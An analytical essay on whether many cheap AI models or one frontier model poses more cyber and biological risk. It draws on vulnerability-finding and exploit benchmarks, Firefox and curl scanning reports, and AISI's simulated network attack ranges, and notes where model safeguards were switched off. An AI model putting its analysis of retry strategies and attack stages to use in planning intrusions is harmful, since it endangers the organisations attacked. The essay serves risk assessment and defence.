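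In tests with equal budgets, cheap models with good scaffolds should match frontier models at searching for software flaws, where failed attempts have few consequences and a program can check the results. They should do worse inside a defended network. In biology, people with both a language model and a design tool should achieve more than people with only one.

If the risk comes mainly from many weaker models, we should expect attackers to often choose ordinary models even when they could get better ones. We should also expect more of the victims to be users of obscure software, and more of the damage to come from flaws that already have a published fix.

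Cheaper models add to the risk of catastrophe only if they make the worst attacks more common, not just the minor ones. If one attack in 100,000 is catastrophic and that share stays the same, ten times as many attacks will cause ten times as many catastrophes. But if cheap models add only minor attacks, the share will fall and the number of catastrophes will not change. A large and lasting rise in AI-assisted attacks, with no rise in the most serious ones, would therefore be strong evidence against the view that many cheaper models add up to catastrophic risk.

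## Whether many weak attempts can replace one strong one

An attack has to succeed at every essential stage, and a weaker model fails more often at each one. The attacker can try again, but the effort this takes depends on how soon a failure becomes apparent and whether the next attempt is likely to fail in the same way.

### A chain of ten tasks

Suppose an abstract attack consists of ten tasks, all of which must succeed. A strong model has a 90% chance of success at each task and a weak one has a 50% chance. If the chance at each task is p, the chance of getting through all ten in one run is

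P = p¹⁰

The chance that a single run succeeds completely is 35% for the strong model and about 0.1% (1 in 1,024) for the weak one. An even chance of at least one complete success takes 2 runs with the strong model and about 710 with the weak one.

If the attacker can check each task immediately and repeat it until it works, a task takes 1/p attempts on average, and the whole chain takes 10/p. That is about 11 attempts for the strong model and 20 for the weak one, so the difference between them shrinks from several hundredfold to less than twofold.

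| | Strong model (90% per task) | Weak model (50% per task) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one full run succeeds | 35% | 0.1% |
| Full runs for an even chance of one success | 2 | 710 |
| Average task attempts if every failure means starting again from the first task | 19 | 2,046 |
| Average task attempts if the attacker can retry each task | 11 | 20 |

Which model is cheaper can depend on whether the attacker can check each task's result. If the weak model costs a tenth as much per attempt and the attacker can retry each failed task, it completes the chain for less than a fifth of the strong model's cost. If every failure means restarting the chain, it costs about eleven times as much as the strong model.

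A check doesn't have to be perfect, but its errors add up along the chain. Suppose it passes every good result and one in ten bad ones. A passing result from the weak model is then good 91% of the time, and all ten results in the chain are good 39% of the time. For the strong model, the figures are 99% and 90%. With this check, the weak model does about as well as the strong model does without one.

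All this assumes that attempts are independent. If they are, and a model has a 50% chance of success at each task, ten attempts raise its chance of succeeding at a given task at least once to 99.9%. But a model could also score 50% on a test by always succeeding at half the tasks and always failing at the other half, in which case repeated attempts wouldn't help. Real models fall somewhere in between, and an average score doesn't show where. If even one task in the chain is beyond the weak model, no number of attempts will get it through.

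Many weak attempts can replace a strong one if the attacker can check results easily, the attempts don't all fail for the same reason, and each attempt has some chance of succeeding at every stage. Most of the recent evidence comes from searching software for flaws, where results are easier to check than in almost any other task.

### Running cheap models again and again

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), from Fort's company AISLE, tested the effect of repeated attempts. Ten small or cheap models each made four passes looking for 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had already found in eight open-source projects. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65. A single pass found about 68% of what the same model found in four, and the three extra passes added 12 to 20 flaws per model.

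Repeated passes by one model helped less than the simple formula would predict, because they agreed on the same flaw more often than independent attempts would. Mixing models worked better. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128. But when the models worked from a short briefing on the code, all forty passes together still missed 11 flaws, nine of them in programs written in C, the language of much basic infrastructure.

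Two features of the test made it easier for the models. Simecek and colleagues told them which files to look at, which removed most of the search. And an AI system had originally found all 95 flaws, so the test left out any that AI systems can't find.

Repetition and variety also helped in other studies of flaw-finding. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), all the models together found 265 confirmed flaws in two runs each, while the best single model, the open-weight GLM-5.3, found 160. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) tested a narrower task, judging whether a suspicious piece of code really had a flaw. It reports that ten runs of a small model covered 97–99% of what each of several stronger models had found. But the ten runs would have cost about $1,600, compared with about $900 for one run of the most expensive model, and the researchers did not run the code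 to check whether the findings were real.

Hacktron, another security company with a product to sell, makes a similar argument about cost in *Why Mythos doesn't matter for us*. It found that small models run repeatedly could beat large ones for most applications, but concedes that browsers and operating systems may need the large ones.

Results from Windows support that exception. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested seven models on twelve components from the core of the operating system. The models had only the compiled programs, with no source code or hints about where to look. Each model had the same limit on how much text it could write per component. A report counted only if it led to a crash that an automated judge could reproduce.

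| Model | Flaws found | Of these, in the last third of the budget | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | $4,318 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | $9,788 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19 | 2 | $208 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15 | 8 | $2,478 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 13 | 5 | $5,020 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $92 |

GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws. The three open-weight models together cost considerably more and found at most 47, assuming no two found the same flaw. GPT-6 Luna, from the same line of cheap models as the winner of AISLE's test, found only 4.

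Extra effort also widened the gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had by far the lowest cost per flaw among the open-weight models, at $11, and an attacker could run it about twenty times for the price of GPT-6 Sol's search. But it found 10 flaws in the first third of its budget, 7 in the second and 2 in the last, so much of the extra spending might turn up few new flaws. Each of the weaker models made only one long search per component, so the results don't show whether twenty fresh starts would have done better than one search twenty times as long.

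Kim and colleagues also recorded which code each model read. GLM 5.3 opened at least 113 of the 154 functions in which some model found a flaw, but reported flaws in only 13 of them. This is a problem for Fort's argument that a cheap model can make up for limited understanding by covering more code, because reading the code helps only if the model can recognise a flaw in it.

The best model's lead was uneven across components, though. GPT-6 Sol found 99 of its 116 flaws in three components that read disks and disk images. It found the other 17 in the remaining nine components, where the three open-weight models together found at most 20, or fewer if some of them found the same flaws.

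### Failures that models share

Using several different models helps only to the extent that they fail on different things. The earlier example of two models that each miss 40% of flaws assumed that their misses were unrelated, so both missed only 16%. If the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

0.4² + r × 0.4 × 0.6

With a correlation of 0.77, this rises to about 34%, so the second model adds very little.

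The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which measured how closely the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models agreed. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. The gains from mixing models in AISLE's test suggest that errors are less correlated in finding flaws than in forecasting, but models share errors on many kinds of task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they agreed on the wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results and 60% in another, about double the chance rate or more. More accurate models agreed with each other more often, so an attacker might gain more from adding a model that makes unusual mistakes than from adding a good one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group averaging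 72% accuracy gets a question right, while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its members make the same mistake.

How much these shared errors matter depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority's answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Trying the models one after another could therefore have got nearly every question right, but only for someone with a reliable way to check the answers. Without that, using the best model alone would have been better than taking the majority's answer.

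Even with a perfect way to check their answers, a group of weaker models may not match a stronger one. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested how well models find errors in mathematical papers. GPT-6 Astra found 555 of them, or 77%, while the best open-weight model found about 52%. Six open-weight models together found 526, or about 73%, counting every error that at least one of them found. Pooling closed most of the gap, but this count leaves out the work of sorting the six models' correct findings from their mistakes.

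### The AISLE and Semgrep tests

In April 2026, Fort made the best-known attempt to match Mythos Preview with weaker models. Fort extracted the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show what the model could do, and gave it to eight small or cheap models with some background on it. All eight, including one that cost only 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was subtler. One model fully recovered it, another recovered part of it, and one declared the code secure.

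A reader then gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the test three times on each of six models. Five flagged the corrected code at least once, and three did so every time.

A model that calls all code faulty will find every flaw, but its answers carry no information. Suppose 100 of a program's 10,000 files have a flaw, and a model flags all of those along with half of the clean ones. Its user then has to check 5,050 files, of which 4,950 are clean. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) tested models on pairs of code samples, one faulty and one corrected, and a quarter of the models flagged both samples in more than 80% of the pairs. Flagging a known flaw in isolated code is therefore weak evidence that a model could have found it unaided.

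*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, gave models less help. Three flagship models and two that Semgrep classed as open-source received the whole file containing each flaw and were asked to find the vulnerability. In eight runs each, none correctly found either flaw. On the OpenBSD file, the open-source Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the right function in all eight runs, although usually not as its main finding, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed it every time. On the FreeBSD file, Opus pointed to the right function in seven runs, after starting with a wrong answer, and Qwen did so in only one. When Semgrep supplied just the faulty function, all the models except Gemini came closer to identifying the OpenBSD flaw, and all three flagship models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw.

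Semgrep argues that AISLE's prompts gave away how the flaws worked. That seems fair, but Semgrep's own result is weaker evidence against the many-models view than it looks. The flagship models failed too, so the test shows a gap between Mythos Preview and every other model then available, rather than between strong models and weak ones. Eight runs are also very few. A model with a one-in-four chance of success per run would fail all eight about 10% of the time, and Anthropic had run Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD.

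The results also depended on how the models were run. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes another replication, in which Vidoc Security ran public models inside an open-source coding agent. Opus 4.6, which had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, found it in all three of Vidoc's runs, while GPT-5.4 found it in none.

A week after his first test, Fort reported a scan in which the model had no hints about where to look. A simple scaffold fed every file in the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 in all, to GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The same model then filtered its findings through further rounds of questions. Hundreds remained, and AISLE's staff reviewed the 30 or 40 that ranked highest, with help from coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer soon confirmed one, and the project's security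 team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the related tests cost less than $100 in total.

The filtering also removed most of the false alarms. Fort ran six models in the scaffold, three times each, on the file with the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in the corrected file in only one of 18. But he did not report rediscovering the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and he expected the scanner to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scan shows that a very cheap model can find some real flaws in important software when people and stronger tools do the final checking, but not that it can find the flaws that matter most to an attacker.

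By August, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product could use Mythos, and Semgrep compared it with other models on one common type of flaw, which lets a user reach someone else's data. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws, which put it 15th out of 17. The open-weight Kimi K3 found about 35 and Claude Opus 5 about 55. The comparison was uneven because Mythos was running in a product that looks for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. Semgrep also found that changing only the scaffold could change the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found by a factor of 6.5, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the comparison. A ranking of models from a single scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker with a better scaffold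 could do.

### What happened with curl and Firefox

Reports from software maintainers are better evidence than tests on already published flaws, but two widely cited reports support opposite conclusions.

In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, received a report from someone who had run Mythos on the project's code. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team accepted one as a low-severity flaw; of the rest, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the AI tools curl had already used, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, though he noted that those tools had easier bugs to find.

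AISLE later found six more security flaws in curl, one of them over 25 years old. Curl's June release fixed these and twelve from other sources. According to AISLE (2026), the next most successful organisation using AI found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. By November, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 security flaws that year.

This is good evidence that a single scan with the best model can miss a lot that other searchers find. It is weaker evidence that cheap models can find what the best model misses. AISLE doesn't say which models found the six flaws, and its system had been working on curl since the previous autumn, while Stenberg's report came from one scan that he did not run. Stenberg's article also prompted a rush of other people to search curl for flaws, which helps explain the record number of fixes in June.

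Finding bugs also proved easier than finding ones an attacker could use. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects reported 45 security flaws in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as security flaws, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. He did not know which model the service used.

In Firefox, by contrast, a single model found most of the security bugs fixed in April 2026. Mozilla fixed 423 that month, up from 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits Mythos Preview with 271 of them, including 180 that Mozilla rated "high" severity. Outside researchers reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods. Mythos Preview therefore found about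 308 in total, compared with fewer than 40 for all the other models.

Anthropic points out that the 271 bugs were more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version of the browser with Opus 4.6. Some of that increase came from better scaffolding. Mozilla credits its progress to both more capable models and much better techniques for using them, and it built most of its system between the two searches. Mozilla doesn't say how much searching each model did, so we can't tell from the totals how well Opus 4.6 would have done with the same system and budget. Still, Mozilla found that upgrading the model improved every part of the process, and it is hard to believe that scaffolding alone accounts for a tenfold increase.

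Differences between the two projects could explain part of the contrast. Firefox is far larger than curl, which has 176,000 lines of code, and AI tools had already removed many of curl's easier flaws. But if the best model's main advantage were in finding the hardest flaws, we would expect it to stand out on code that had already lost many of its easier ones, and on curl it didn't. One scan is too little to settle the matter. I think the two cases show only that the best model can find far more flaws than its predecessors in a large program, and that a variety of searchers will still find flaws it misses.

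Both cases are about finding flaws. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was much wider in building working attacks, at least in April.

### Why software is quick to check and laboratory biology is not

Repeated attempts work well on software largely because a computer can often check the results. If a flaw lets a program misuse its memory, someone can run the program and see whether it crashes. Carlini and colleagues say that standard tools separate real flaws of this kind from imagined ones perfectly. When they sent Mozilla 112 reports of such bugs from Opus 4.6, all were genuine. Mozilla's early experiments with AI had produced too many false alarms to be practical, until a scaffold let the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw. An attacker can do the same on a private copy of the program, reset it after each failure and run a thousand copies at once.

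Some software flaws are harder to check because they don't cause a crash. If a program shows one customer another customer's records, somebody has to know that the records should have been private. Human reviewers therefore still do much of the checking. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that when the security company Palo Alto Networks used several of the strongest models on its own products, about 30% of findings were false alarms, although the rate fell as the models learned more about those products. According to Anthropic, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview reported as serious in open-source software, and judged 91% to be real and 62% to be as serious, or nearly as serious, as the model had said. Once attackers are inside someone else's network, they also can't check quickly and privately whether an attempt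 has worked.

Laboratory biology lacks most of these advantages. An experiment can take days or weeks and uses up materials and a skilled person's time, and nobody can copy a laboratory a thousand times to run more experiments at once. A failed experiment often doesn't reveal which step went wrong, and because living material and human handling vary, repeating the same instructions may not give the same result. A model can quickly predict whether a design will work, but the prediction still has to be tested, and a second model that agrees may be making the same mistake. Nobody can harmlessly test how a disease would spread through a population.

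Suppose each attempt at a task in the chain of ten takes two weeks and the attacker makes one attempt at a time. If the attacker can check and retry each task, the strong model's user finishes in about 22 weeks on average and the weak model's user in 40. If every failure means restarting the whole chain, the averages are 37 weeks and 79 years. More teams working in parallel would shorten the wait, but each would need its own equipment, materials and trained people, and each would increase the chance of discovery.

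A low model price also matters much less in the laboratory. If each laboratory attempt costs $10,000, it hardly matters whether the model's advice cost ten dollars or ten cents. Even with reliable checks at every stage, the chain would cost about $111,000 with the strong model and $200,000 with the weak one. When the model is the main expense, as it often is in searching software for flaws, the savings from a cheaper model can cover its extra failures, but in a laboratory they are too small to cover the failed experiments.

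## What simulated network attacks show about capability thresholds

Finding a flaw is one stage of a cyberattack, and most later stages take place inside the target's network. Attacks on simulated networks can show whether success rates jump once a model is capable enough, as the best-system view predicts, or whether weaker models can close much of the gap with more attempts and better scaffolds.

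### How AISI builds and scores a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks safely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has experts build its ranges from machines, services and deliberate weaknesses. The experts arrange the weaknesses in a chain, so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. The model being tested starts with access to the network and works without human help.

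The best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model usually gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score is the average number of steps it completes. AISI also counts how many runs reach the end.

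Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack. It finished 3 of its 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with an average of 16 steps and no complete run. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners, finished 6 of 10 runs.

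Progress from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview looks steady if measured by average steps completed, which rose by about a third, but looks like a threshold if measured by complete attacks, which went from none to three in ten.

### Gradual skill and sudden success

When an attack has many steps, gradual improvement at each step can produce a sudden improvement in the chance of completing the whole attack. If all 32 steps are equally hard, that chance is p³², where p is the chance of getting through each step.

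| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% still almost never finishes the attack, but a smaller rise, from 95% to 99%, nearly quadruples its chance of finishing. The rate of complete attacks, which is what matters to the people being attacked, can therefore jump even when the underlying skills improve smoothly.

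The results from The Last Ones suggest that some of its 32 steps are harder than others. If a model had the same chance p of completing each step, it would complete p + p² + … + p³² steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which would require p to be about 95.3%. It should then have finished about two runs in ten. It finished none, which would happen about 9% of the time if the steps were equally hard. Mythos Preview also finished fewer runs than its average would predict, three instead of four or five. Ten runs per model are too few to be sure, but we would expect these results if a few hard steps stopped most of the runs.

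The results for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model when AISI tested it in mid-2026, fit the same pattern. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that scores alone don't show why a model stalls. It may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may lose track of a long task. The best-system view depends on the first explanation, because a better scaffold can often help a model keep track of a long task.

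The Last Ones is also an easy target. It has no defenders and little defensive software, and actions that would set off alarms in a real company carry no penalty. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### Zero Energy

The Decoder reports that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could complete nearly all of The Last Ones. AISI had been building harder ranges, and on December 1, 2026, it announced results from the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a network with stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no route in that was put there deliberately.

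Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research parts and follows many recommended practices, such as encrypting or signing internal traffic and reserving one workstation for administrators. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part and gave them no further guidance.

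| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

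This is the clearest jump in any published test of a whole attack. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself capable enough to nearly finish The Last Ones. The two Astra models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools.

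AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold without finding zero-days if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal, which is close to what Zero Energy tests.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the limits that AISI put on its findings:

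- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software had no security fixes from September 2026 or later.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.
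- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems.

Most of these made the task easier than attacking a well-run company would be. The last could have made it easier or harder, because old systems and careless users often give attackers a way in. None of them obviously explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the range that its successors always beat. They leave more doubt about how the Astra models would do against real defenders than about the size of the gap between the models.

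We also can't conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success was zero. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still fail 12 attempts in a row 28% of the time. Success on Zero Energy means reaching a single goal, so the result doesn't show how close Sol came.

The difference between the same two models looks more gradual on FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular. It uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, and sorts the challenges by difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, and found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. An improvement that looks gradual across many targets of varying difficulty can look like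 a switch from failure to success on a single target.

### ExploitBench

Whole-network tests mix many skills. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) isolates the skill of turning a known flaw in well-protected software into a working attack, which may be among the hardest steps. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with all its usual protections on. Each model received the published fix for the flaw and had 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. Automatic checks recorded how far it got. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three runs.

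| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| Gains some control inside the protected area | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Gets outside the protected area | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirects the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

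Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grows at every stage. It triggered about 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5, gained some control on 2.7 times as many, and broke out of the protected area on ten times as many. With extra prompting during the run, Mythos Preview reached the last stage on 16 flaws, compared with 18 without it. GPT-5.5 reached that stage on one flaw, and only inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

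The benchmark also directly tests whether many weaker models can match a stronger one. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview and eight models that anyone could use. The eight fully exploited one flaw between them in about 2,100 runs, while Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 in its first 123 runs. Using a variety of weaker models added almost nothing because nearly all of them stopped at the same two stages.

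GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed similarly on other tests. MindStudio's *Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Pass the 'Last Ones' Cyberattack Benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed it in 3 of 10. With so few runs, that difference could easily be luck. Mythos Preview was also only slightly ahead on CyberGym, a large benchmark that tests whether a model can crash a program by triggering a known flaw. This is consistent with GPT-5.5 doing fairly well in the early stages of ExploitBench.

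A model that crosses a threshold in one skill may not cross one in another. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview was far ahead of every public model at breaking hardened software, but ordinary customers could already use a model that was about as good at getting through a weakly defended network, provided its safeguards didn't block them. Withholding Mythos Preview kept the first ability from attackers but did much less to keep the second from them.

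ExploitBench did not stay hard for long. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it by September, up from 78.5% for the previous model.

Governments have used the same benchmark to judge open-weight models. On July 23, 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which includes ExploitBench results for Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2.6. The assessment came out about a week before the model's weights were due for release. Early testing matters most for open-weight models because nobody can undo their release. The choice of benchmark also matters because, in May, Kimi K2.6 and its peers were furthest behind at building attacks on hardened software. Progress in that skill would be stronger evidence of an approaching threshold than another good score on easier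 tasks.

### Whether more spending closes the gap

On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, models kept completing more steps as they used more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more.

Weaker models are also much cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro completed fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the frontier when it came out. The extra runs would not get an attacker any further if they all stopped at the same hard step.

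*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) showed that the weaker models in ExploitBench had often stopped too soon. In May, Lee and Brumley had concluded from ExploitBench's results that a shortage of turns did not explain these models' failures, because most of them stopped before using all their turns. Six months later, Kang, Gwon and Park ran two newer open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for up to 2,000 turns on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited with or without extra prompting.

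When MiMo and DeepSeek could stop at any point, neither fully exploited any of the 21 flaws. When a better scaffold kept them working, MiMo fully exploited 5 and DeepSeek 2. Kang and colleagues also measured what share of 16 abilities the models demonstrated for each flaw. MiMo's score rose from 32% to 67%. GPT-5.5 scored 59% and Mythos Preview 91%, but both had only 300 turns.

This is good evidence for the many-models view because an open-weight model passed a stage that had stopped nearly every public model in May. Some of the improvement since then came from newer models, but that can't explain why MiMo did better with the scaffold than without it. MiMo's first attempt was far below what it could do.

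But extra turns brought diminishing gains. In an earlier experiment with a simpler scaffold, DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 new abilities per flaw between turns 101 and 200, and only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Extra turns also helped less on harder flaws, adding 2.4 abilities on those that Mythos Preview had fully exploited and 1.2 on those it had not.

The weaker model, MiMo, costs less per success. Its runs cost about $15 each. Even if it had also made three runs on each of the other 20 flaws at that price and fully exploited none of them, it would have cost about $360 per flaw exploited. Mythos Preview cost about $1,400 per flaw exploited, at an average of $204 per run. An attacker who needs any one way into a browser would spend less with MiMo. But MiMo has not been shown, at any price tested so far, to exploit the other 16 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited, and an attacker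 can't choose which flaws a particular victim has left unfixed.

Scaffolds may matter even more for whole attacks. The American defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap scaffold then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. If those models had lacked an essential skill, a scaffold should not have been enough for them to catch up. They more probably struggled to organise a long task, which is the second of the two explanations for why GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones.

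Nobody has shown the same for Zero Energy, where the models had to work out new techniques. However, AISI says a larger budget, a better scaffold or a person guiding the model could improve on its results, and that might be true of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as its successors. The case for a threshold would be considerably weaker if Sol succeeded with ten times the budget, and stronger if it repeatedly failed.

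### What happens above the threshold

For now, Zero Energy supports the claim that some attacks have a hardest step that only the newest models can take. Later results fit the other view better. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time on this range, but GPT-6.2 Astra cut the median cost by about 60% and the time by nearly two thirds. Once a model can complete an attack, further progress makes the attack cheaper and faster, so more people can attempt it more often.

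At $168 each, a thousand such attacks would cost $168,000, which a criminal group could easily afford. The main obstacle for an attacker would therefore be getting GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, rather than money, as the careful form of the best-system view holds. If that obstacle disappeared, for example because someone released an open-weight model with the same ability, the many-models view would apply instead, because every group that could pay for the computing power could carry out the same attack. The NCSC has already responded to AISI's results. On the day they came out, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to reconsider their risks.

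Real attacks should succeed less often than those on Zero Energy, because real companies can respond. The security company Alias Robotics, which sells AI tools for this kind of work, cites experiments in which AI attackers fully compromised ordinary cyber ranges but succeeded only 0–55% of the time against ranges with an active defender. The wide spread suggests that success depends heavily on the particular attacker and defender.

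How much a defender's response matters also depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the response cuts the success rate of a $168 attack to 5%. Each success then costs $3,360 on average and comes with 19 failures. A criminal who will take money from any company can spread those failures over 19 different companies and hardly notice them. Someone who wants to shut down one particular power company has to make every attempt against the same defenders, who may discover the first and close the way in before the second. Repeating attacks cheaply therefore adds more to the number of ordinary victims than to the danger for any single well-defended target, unless many different targets would serve the attacker's purpose equally well.

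## How long the best models keep their lead

The safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra keep its abilities from attackers only until someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things. The shorter this delay is, the less the two views disagree. The choice between them would matter for a long time if the delay were ten years, but if it is five months, they describe two stages of one process. The best-system view is right while only a few closed models have a dangerous ability, and once an open-weight model has it, the many-models view is right.

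Different abilities are at different stages. The ability to break into a small, weakly defended network had reached the second stage by July 2026, when the open-weight Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, according to NIST. In early December, no open-weight model was known to have completed Zero Energy.

### How researchers measure the lag

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the closed model it roughly matches. In its July 2026 analysis, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks. The easiest needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest were meant for people with ten or more years of experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.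 On AISI's cyber ranges, it did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it considers the longer figure less certain. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But a catastrophic attack would resemble the ranges more than the short tasks, and the open-weight models were further behind on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks but more than seven months behind on the range called The Last Ones.

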